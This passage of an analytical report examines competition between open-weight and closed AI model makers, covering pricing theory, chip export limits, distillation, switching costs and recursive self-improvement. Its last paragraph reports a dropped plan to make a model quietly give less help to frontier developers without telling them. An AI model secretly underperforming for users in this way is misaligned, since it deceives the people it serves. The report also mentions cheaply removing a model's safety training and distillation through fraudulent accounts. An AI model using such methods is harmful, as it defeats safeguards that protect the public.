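| Medium | Defend | High | Restricted | Stays |
| High | Dominate | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays |

Under Harvest, the maker expects to lose the customer anyway, so it opens everything to encourage use and charges as much as it can until then. Under Dominate, it accepts a low fee at first because the customer will build up enough experience to stay.

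A law requiring full openness can therefore leave people worse off, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. Suppose the customer's product creates $10 million of benefit in each period under Dominate, or $20 million in total. If the law makes it so easy to leave that the maker can no longer keep the customer, the maker switches to Harvest and raises its first fee. The customer then adapts the model less, so the first period's benefit falls to $6 million. The rival's model is now easier to adapt, so the second period's benefit rises to $12 million. The total falls to $18 million. If the second period's benefit had risen to $15 million, the law would have helped.

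The trap can disappear if customers can apply their experience to any maker's model. That may describe many AI developers fairly well, since those on Vercel and OpenRouter change models readily. In the theory, the maker can also charge a fee for a fully open model, which a licence like Apache 2.0 rules out. Because the analysis holds the quality of the models fixed, it helps explain how open a maker will choose to be, but not whether the maker can afford to train a successor.

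Xu and colleagues also find that subsidizing the use of AI models can backfire. If the government pays part of the customer's bill, a maker that was using Dominate may switch to Defend. It then raises its fee by more than the subsidy and publishes less, so the customer pays more and finds the model harder to adapt. A government that wants more open models might do better to pay for training, on the condition that the maker publishes the result.

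*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate whether releasing a model openly benefits its maker. In the paper's model, developers who build on an open release produce applications, training data and knowledge about how people use the release. The maker uses these to improve its next AI model, which attracts more developers.

They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. If publishing a model costs its maker $100 million in lost sales and help to rivals, the maker immediately recovers less than $50 million, and the rest has to come from later models.

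But Jamison and Yu, two economists at the University of Florida, did not observe those later benefits directly. They set the costs of openness so that their economic model matched what makers had done, then calculated how large the future benefits must be to justify those decisions. They could therefore infer large future benefits even if a company published a model to sell chips or was simply wrong to publish it. The company's rivals can also learn from what outside developers publish. The estimate is better evidence that openness loses money at first than that makers will recover that money.

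Jamison and Yu also cite Habibi (2025), who found that companies may have less incentive to publish a model as it gets closer to the frontier. Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed fits that pattern, but Moonshot released K3 even though it came close to the best closed models.

### Limits on renting advanced chips

US export rules had already stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. The Information reported that such chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

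Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required suppliers to get an export licence before shipping advanced US chips to a data centre abroad if the centre provides Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200 chips, according to a law firm cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to run a model for some customers, but training a frontier model usually takes thousands.

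Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. (K2 and K3 were a year apart, but Moonshot released K2.5 between them.) The rule could also delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

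The best models gain about 1.03 units of capability a year, according to the earlier estimates. If a maker always launches at the same distance behind them, it falls a further 0.52 units behind during a six-month wait for its next model, or 1.03 during a twelve-month wait. Averaged over the whole wait, the longer interval adds about 0.26 units to the gap. In spring 2026 the best open-weight model was 0.39 units behind the best model, so a similar delay at every open-weight maker would widen that gap by about two-thirds.

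Some makers would slow down less than others. Meta and Nvidia can use American chips freely, and Z.ai has increased its use of Chinese chips to run its models. Z.ai is also trying to reduce the computing it needs. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters, but Z.ai says it matches models three or four times as large.

Supporters of the rule argue that the United States should not let Chinese companies rent the chips it forbids them to buy. The rule may also reduce American companies' sales, and it gives Chinese developers another reason to switch to Chinese chips. Data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, to $7.19 an hour, in the weeks up to 24 November (The Business Times). If the rule caused some of that fall, it made AI slightly cheaper for everyone else.

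Enforcement of chip restrictions is another uncertainty. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted chips. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Such a server usually holds eight chips, so if the documents are genuine, the deal covered only about 256 chips.

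### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a more capable model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies commonly distill their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the makers of closed models forbid in their terms.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers cost about $480,000 in total. That is very little for so many examples from a frontier model, though a developer would still have to pay for the rest of its training.

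Closed makers object that they pay for research while a competitor copies the results and sells them for less. In the earlier theory, distillation reduces the cost of developing the open product and narrows the gap in quality, both of which hurt closed makers. Their critics reply that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. The law on using one model's answers to train another is also unsettled.

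Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. The best evidence that it matters is that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their safeguards against distillation, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. This is a single anonymous account, and a 3-trillion-parameter model could be late for many reasons.

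Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Safeguards against copying work only if every maker of a strong model has them, and they cannot protect an open-weight model. Anyone can download Muse Spark Open and collect its answers on their own computers, where Meta cannot see them. Each strong open-weight release therefore makes it cheaper for other developers to reach the same level, even if makers of closed models stop all copying of theirs.

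### Should governments limit open weights?

US policy has generally favoured open weights. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models. The case for doing so became more urgent a year later, when K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models.

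The case for limiting open-weight models is mainly about security. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights for cyberattacks or other harm. Developers can monitor a closed model for misuse and block accounts, but they have no such control over downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Safety training gives limited protection because users can undo it. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

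On 24 July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations published a letter defending open weights. According to Xu and colleagues, the coalition argued that open weights make AI more adaptable, strengthen competition, and help customers avoid depending on one supplier and keep control of the knowledge they build up. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open weights, since cloud companies earn money by hosting open-weight models. Makers of closed models would likewise benefit from limits on their competitors.

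The letter's points about competition do not resolve the security concern, because lower prices would not make a dangerous capability safer. But the danger depends on what open weights add to what people can already do. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a new capability will usually appear first in a model whose maker can monitor its use. That gives governments and software companies some time to prepare, though perhaps not enough.

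The effect of US limits on open-weight models would depend on their form. If the United States stopped only American companies from publishing powerful models, developers could still download Chinese ones, and Meta and Nvidia would have less reason to train competing models. If it stopped American hosting companies from offering Chinese models, the makers of those models would lose licence fees and some sales, but existing copies would keep working. A rule could instead require makers to test a model for serious risks before release, as Meta says it did with Muse Spark Open. If that rule set a fixed ceiling on capability, open-weight models would fall further behind each year as closed ones improved.

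China may impose limits of its own. In a July 2026 speech, its leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that other analysts thought new rules could be close as Z.ai's models approached the frontier. Chinese developers receive most of what US businesses spend on open-weight models, so a decision in Beijing could affect the supply of new ones more than any American law. If China stopped new releases, most large open-weight models would have to come from companies like Meta and Nvidia.

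## How far does the smartphone comparison carry over to AI models?

Android and the iPhone have both lasted partly because few users switch between them, and AI companies cannot count on the same protection. Someone who moves from Android to an iPhone has to buy a new phone, transfer years of photographs and messages, and learn a new system, and will then probably keep the phone for several years. A developer who moves a program from one AI model to another may need to edit only one line of code, and can change it back the same afternoon.

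A developer can also use several models and route each job to the one that suits it best. Suppose a company gives AI 1,000 jobs a day, 800 of them simple and 200 difficult. A closed model costs $1 a job and does all of them well. An open-weight model costs 10 cents a job but fails at the difficult ones, and each failure costs $50 to fix.

| How the company assigns the jobs | Paid for the closed model | Paid for the open-weight model | Repairs | Total |
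|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the closed model | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Every job to the right model | $200 | $80 | $0 | $280 |
| Ten difficult jobs to the wrong model | $190 | $81 | $500 | $771 |

If each task is routed perfectly between open-weight and closed models, the closed maker keeps the customer but loses 80% of the revenue. Apple doesn't have this problem, because someone who needs an expensive phone for only a few tasks still pays for the whole phone. Open-weight and closed models can therefore easily share a customer, but the closed maker may earn much less from that customer than Apple would from a similar one.

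However, misrouting ten jobs would cost the company about two-thirds of the saving. A company with a hundredth as many jobs would save at most $7.20 a day, which would not pay for setting up the routing and checking the results.

### Most companies still rely on one model

Companies divide tasks among models less than they could. Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of the firms in Microsoft's Azure data used only one model a month in mid-2025, down from over 75% two years earlier. Most of the rest put more than 90% of their use on one model, though a substantial minority of the firms with several models gave a second one at least 15% of their use. The researchers conclude that most firms were trying out other models rather than choosing a different one for each task.

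Other evidence seems to show much more mixing. In a January 2026 survey of 100 very large companies, Wang and colleagues found that 81% used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. *Demand for LLMs* reports that each of four popular applications used a mix of models in early 2025. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second.

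These findings can all be true. The survey counts models that a company is only testing. The application data combine thousands of users, each of whom might use a single model. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would appear to use only one company's models. The Azure figures also weight small and large firms equally, although large firms gain more from routing. Those figures are well over a year old, and on Vercel's gateway many heavy users changed much of their mix of models within a month in 2026.

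Few iPhone owners keep an Android phone so that they can switch quickly, but a company that sends 95% of its work to one AI model can still benefit from having tested another. It knows what the alternative can do and can move quickly if its main supplier raises prices.

### Does AI have network effects?

Apps created the main network effect in smartphones, because developers had to write a separate version for each system. Programs that use AI models mostly exchange text with them, so switching models requires far less rewriting. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one standard interface. An AI model with few users can therefore work with most of the same programs as a popular one, whereas Windows Phone lacked many of the apps available on iPhones and Android phones.

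Tools could have created a similar effect, since agents need connections to calendars, databases and other software. If ten models each needed their own connection to 100 tools, developers would need to build 1,000 connections. With a common standard, they need only 110, one for each model and one for each tool. Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, which now belongs to a foundation outside the company. O'Reilly thinks open protocols like this matter more for competition than whether a model's weights are public.

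Usage data is a more likely source of network effects. When people use a maker's own agent, the maker can see which tasks fail and train the next model on them. A better model then attracts more users, who supply more data. In his newsletter essay *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs can dominate open-weight ones. The maker of an open-weight model learns little from people who run it on another company's computers.

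If this effect were already strong, the leading model maker should be getting harder to overtake. Yet over 39 months, first place on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, changed hands 21 times, and no model held it for more than about five months (心怡, 2026, *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*). The companies at the top have mostly been closed makers, however, so data could be helping them as a group. Agents also became popular too recently to have a long record.

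Individual uses of AI can be very concentrated even though the whole market is not. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration on OpenRouter with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. Translation scored nearly 8,000 in 2025, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two makers. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, while the overall market scored much lower. The leading model in one use did not necessarily lead in others, and in programming the leading model changed quickly.

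An AI assistant's memory of its user's habits, projects and past conversations makes it harder for that user to leave. This memory does not create a network effect by itself, because storing one person's information does not make the assistant more useful to anyone else.

### Are switching costs rising?

Wang and colleagues think customers are finding it harder to switch models. Many of OpenAI's customers in their survey still used its older models, often because those models "work well enough", and only 46% had its latest ones in production. Among Anthropic's customers, 75% used its latest models. But customers who keep an old model may be satisfied with it, so this is weak evidence that switching has become harder. The same survey found that large companies were doing less fine-tuning and relying more on written instructions and routing. That should make switching easier, because a company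 can reuse its instructions with another model but cannot transfer its fine-tuning.

O'Reilly gives a better reason to expect switching to become harder. Developers used to control much of a model's behaviour through instructions they could read and edit. The makers of closed models now build more of that behaviour into the weights, and an agent's memory and settings may be stored in an account with its maker. A company that has spent a year correcting an agent's mistakes could lose much of that work by switching. Open-source agent programs such as Goose and Pi, and memory that users can move between agents, make switching easier.

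Short model lives also reduce the extra cost of switching to another maker. A company that upgrades from one Claude model to the next has to test its product again anyway. If that test costs $30,000 and testing a rival's model costs $50,000, switching makers adds only $20,000. AI customers may face this decision several times a year, rather than every few years as phone owners do, since the typical frontier version loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks.

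Even so, buyers have not always switched to a cheaper model that scores better, despite low switching costs. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more on OpenRouter than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost less than half as much and scored higher on one coding test. *Demand for LLMs* suggests that Claude may have been better in ways that tests miss, and may also have been better integrated with coding tools.

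Lock-in may also move from the model to the software that chooses which model to use. Google's Gemini agent, launched in October 2026, chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost. Technology analyst Nick Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that whoever makes this choice for a company controls the relationship with that customer. Google could then keep a customer while sending some of the work to Anthropic's Claude. The nearest equivalent in phones is Google's search business, which earns money from iPhone owners as well as Android owners.

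### Many makers instead of one Google

Google sponsors Android, but no single company sponsors open-weight models. By December 2025, OpenRouter had offered models from 75 open-weight makers and 10 closed ones, according to Demirer and colleagues.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes how their licences differ too. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which has few conditions. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has a clause for larger hosts, as Kimi K3's does. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies with over $10 billion in revenue. Courts have not tested many of these terms.

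Having many makers does less damage to open-weight AI than fragmentation might do to Android, because most programs can use any maker's models. With many makers, the open tier can also survive the loss of a sponsor. If five makers each had a 50% chance of giving up open weights in the next two years, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would give up is about 3%. But their decisions are not independent, because a single rule from Beijing could affect most of the leading makers.

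The two tiers may also depend on each other in a way the phone systems do not. If Chinese companies have trained their models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, the closed makers have paid for part of the open tier's research. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, describes the open models in that case as "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Cheap open models could then weaken the companies whose research they rely on, and open-weight progress might slow if those companies ran short of money.

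### Both kinds last

Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank expects open and closed AI to coexist in the long term. Ma reports that Cox also laid out the case for the opposite result, in which open AI, like VHS, could win by being good enough, cheaper and available everywhere, even if its rival performed better. Cox still thinks the two will improve each other, with open models holding down closed makers' prices and closed models setting the standard for quality and safety.

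His forecast holds only if enough buyers keep paying for quality that open-weight models lack and enough sponsors keep funding open-weight models. Both conditions held in 2026. US companies spent more on both proprietary and open-weight models than a year earlier, and investors and sponsors covered the open-weight makers' losses. But usage shares are far less steady than they were in phones. On OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of tokens has roughly doubled since late 2025.

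Cox could reply that his forecast does not depend on any particular company keeping its customers. Android and iOS each depend on one company, but a tier of AI models can last if new makers replace those that fail. Routing also helps, because it lets customers split their work between the tiers. This flexibility makes the forecast hard to test. A market in which closed models took 99% of spending would still contain "a combination of the two", so the important question is whether the smaller tier could earn enough to fund new models.

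### A few closed makers and a larger open economy

Lambert predicted in Interconnects (June 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google would form an oligopoly at the top of the market, much as a few companies dominate cloud computing today. He compares their customers to iPhone buyers who could save money with Android but would have to put up with many small annoyances. He thinks the argument for buying the best is even stronger at work, because a better agent lets people get more done. Lambert says he would pay $2,000 a month for his own coding tools.

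He expects the businesses around open-weight models to be worth far more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic, but with the money spread across hosts, companies that adapt models and many others. A typical customer would find a model good enough for a repetitive task and keep using it, because setting up a replacement is expensive.

This forecast holds only if two kinds of demand stay separate. People who constantly bring an AI new problems must keep finding closed models better, and companies with repetitive work must find open-weight models good enough. The 2026 data fit the first part fairly well, since Anthropic kept most of its share of spending on Vercel's gateway while Google's cheap models lost work to DeepSeek. Kimi K3 makes the separation less certain, because developers use it for the same long agent tasks as Claude.

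The second part is much further from being true. Menlo Ventures estimates that of every $100 US companies spend on models, about $4 goes to open-weight models and $96 to closed ones. For the open economy to be larger than even these sales of closed models, other businesses built on open-weight models would have to bring in more than $92. Some of that money may already exist in places Menlo does not count, such as companies' own servers and products like Cursor's Composer. Lambert is also looking five to ten years ahead and expects the open economy to develop more slowly. Companies' spending on open-weight models is growing quickly, but one year's growth from such a small base is weak evidence of how it will grow over the next ten.

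Lambert has been wrong or early before. In April 2026 he thought Chinese open-weight makers might have trouble raising money later that year, but Moonshot and Z.ai raised billions of dollars in July. He expected any shortage of money to affect models only three to nine months later, so the forecast could still come true in 2027.

### Open-weight models limit what closed makers can charge

Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A buyer with a good free alternative can refuse to pay much more for a closed model, even if that buyer never uses the alternative.

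Economists call a market contestable when the threat of new competitors keeps prices down. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, applies this idea to open-weight models, while admitting that the theory assumes almost no sunk costs, whereas training a frontier model is expensive. The theory fits better once a developer has published a model's weights, because a host can then enter the market by renting chips and leave by ending the rental, without paying for training.

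As in the earlier example, a closed maker can charge at most the price of the open-weight alternative plus whatever its extra quality is worth to the buyer. That limit would disappear for buyers who had no adequate open-weight alternative, and it would rise if open-weight makers charged more. For example, if hosts had to give Moonshot 30% of their revenue, a host that now charges $1 would need to charge $1.43 to keep $1.

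Listed prices give this forecast only modest support. Demirer and colleagues found that a closed model's price changed in 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for an open-weight model at a given host. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. Anthropic launched new Claude models at about the same prices as the old ones, although much cheaper open-weight models were available. Because each new model was better, its customers in effect paid less for a given level of quality.

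Competition between closed makers also lowers prices. 心怡 recounts that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched it at a quarter of the price. Open-weight models do not always push closed models' prices down. Kimi K3, for example, launched at exactly Claude Sonnet's standard price. A strong open-weight maker that needs money may prefer to charge as much as its closed rivals.

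Patience could answer that stable prices prove little, because nobody knows what closed makers would have charged without open-weight models, and the threat of customers switching could hold prices down even if none do. One test would be whether, after a strong open-weight release, closed models' prices fall more for the kinds of work the new model does well. The evidence from profits is also unclear. According to Patience, Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but its adjusted operating margin was only 11%. Limits on prices could explain that modest margin, but so could heavy spending on research and chips.

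The forecast depends on makers continuing to publish models close to the frontier. Alderson's essay warns that makers are becoming less willing to do this, and compares open-weight models to the generic drugs that hold down the prices of branded ones, according to daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*. Meta, however, returned to open weights in October 2026. At least on OpenRouter, Patience's argument no longer depends on the threat alone, since open-weight models account for most of the use there.

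### Open models replace closed ones, as Linux replaced Unix

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Linux had displaced the closed versions of Unix and that he expected AI to develop similarly. He also expected Meta's Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, and said that selling access to models was not Meta's business model.

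Meta has moved away from much of this by starting to charge for access and keeping its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Even Muse Spark Open's licence treats large hosts differently from everyone else, which no Linux licence does. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that by February 2026 the open models people compared with the frontier came from China, whereas previously they had almost always been Meta's Llama models.

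Zuckerberg's forecast about open AI models could still be right even though his company did not lead the field. Linux also had a much larger share of shipments than of revenue for years before its revenue overtook Unix's.

But open-weight models lack two advantages that helped Linux. Linux let companies replace expensive Unix machines with cheap ones, whereas open-weight and closed models run on the same kinds of chips. A closed model's maker may have lower running costs. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which lets it use whatever is cheapest or available. Linux also improved because thousands of programmers could add their work to a shared version. Outsiders can adapt an open-weight model, but nobody has an easy way to combine thousands of adaptations into a better model.

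O'Reilly draws a different lesson from the same history. In the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft tried to control the web by building everything into their own products. The open-source Apache web server became the most popular because anyone could extend it without permission. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are repeating the mistake. His approach requires that customers be able to replace any part of an AI system, whether or not the model is open. The example is less one-sided than he suggests, because Microsoft's web server still ran a large minority of websites for many years after Apache took the lead.

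### Closed labs pull ahead

All of these forecasts assume that open-weight makers stay fairly close to the frontier. Open-weight makers might fall behind if AI begins to do most AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement, because the company with the best model would then improve fastest.

Anthropic made a version of this argument to investors in November 2026, in a video for its planned stock market listing (transcribed in Willison, 2026). Co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing do the work of 100. Multipliers compound, so adding one of 1.5 would make the total sixfold. Brown said they were hard for others to replicate, and that Claude would eventually find them on its own, at an increasing pace. According to the video, one of Anthropic's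 models also got Claude running on AMD chips in three days. Similar work had previously taken dozens of engineers several months.

Faster discovery could widen a closed lab's lead even if rivals copied every discovery after the same delay. Suppose the lab improves training efficiency 1.5-fold every three months. A rival four months behind then needs about 1.7 times as much computing to train an equally good model. If the lab speeds up to a threefold improvement every three months, the same delay leaves the rival needing about 4.3 times as much.

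Lambert agrees that AI is making research faster, but he doubts that each gain will speed up the next. He raised three objections in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March. The first is that AI is good at improving one measurable result, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together and produce a model that people find useful. The second is that each extra agent adds less, because agents tend to propose similar solutions and few researchers could think of 300 worthwhile tasks for them every day. The third is that people still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, and experiments take time.

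His second objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the total gain.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Total speed-up if it goes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5.0 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 19.6 times |

Brown and Lambert disagree mainly about how large the remaining part will be. If Claude can find multipliers entirely on its own, that part could become very small. Lambert repeated in October that models would be "superhuman distributed GPU engineers in a few years", but that this would not make them dramatically different in nature (Lambert, 2026, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*). In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he also suggests that the anxious, competitive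 culture of the leading labs encourages their staff to expect sudden change. Brown was speaking to people to whom Anthropic wanted to sell shares.

Among released models, closed labs had not pulled away by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI found that open-weight models still trailed closed ones by about four months on average. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes an earlier cycle in which DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, while OpenAI was already working on a new kind of model that reasoned step by step. Mozilla similarly says that the gap "resets every release cycle". It estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, though such short trends can easily change.

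Those who expect closed labs to pull away can reply that these comparisons leave out unreleased models that the labs use internally. The labs' heavy use of coding agents is also very recent. An OpenAI chart that Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Most of the rise came after late July, too late to have much effect on the models that Mozilla compared in September.

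Even rapid self-improvement would not necessarily protect today's leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it could secure America's lead over China, but Whitfill thinks this is far from obvious. If anyone could rent the leading lab's best model, rivals could use it to speed up their own research. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to prevent this by having Claude Fable 5 give less help to people building frontier models, without telling them. It dropped the plan after researchers objected, but its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. An open-weight maker that obeys such terms has to speed up its research with models that don't carry them, including open-weight ones that are several months behind.
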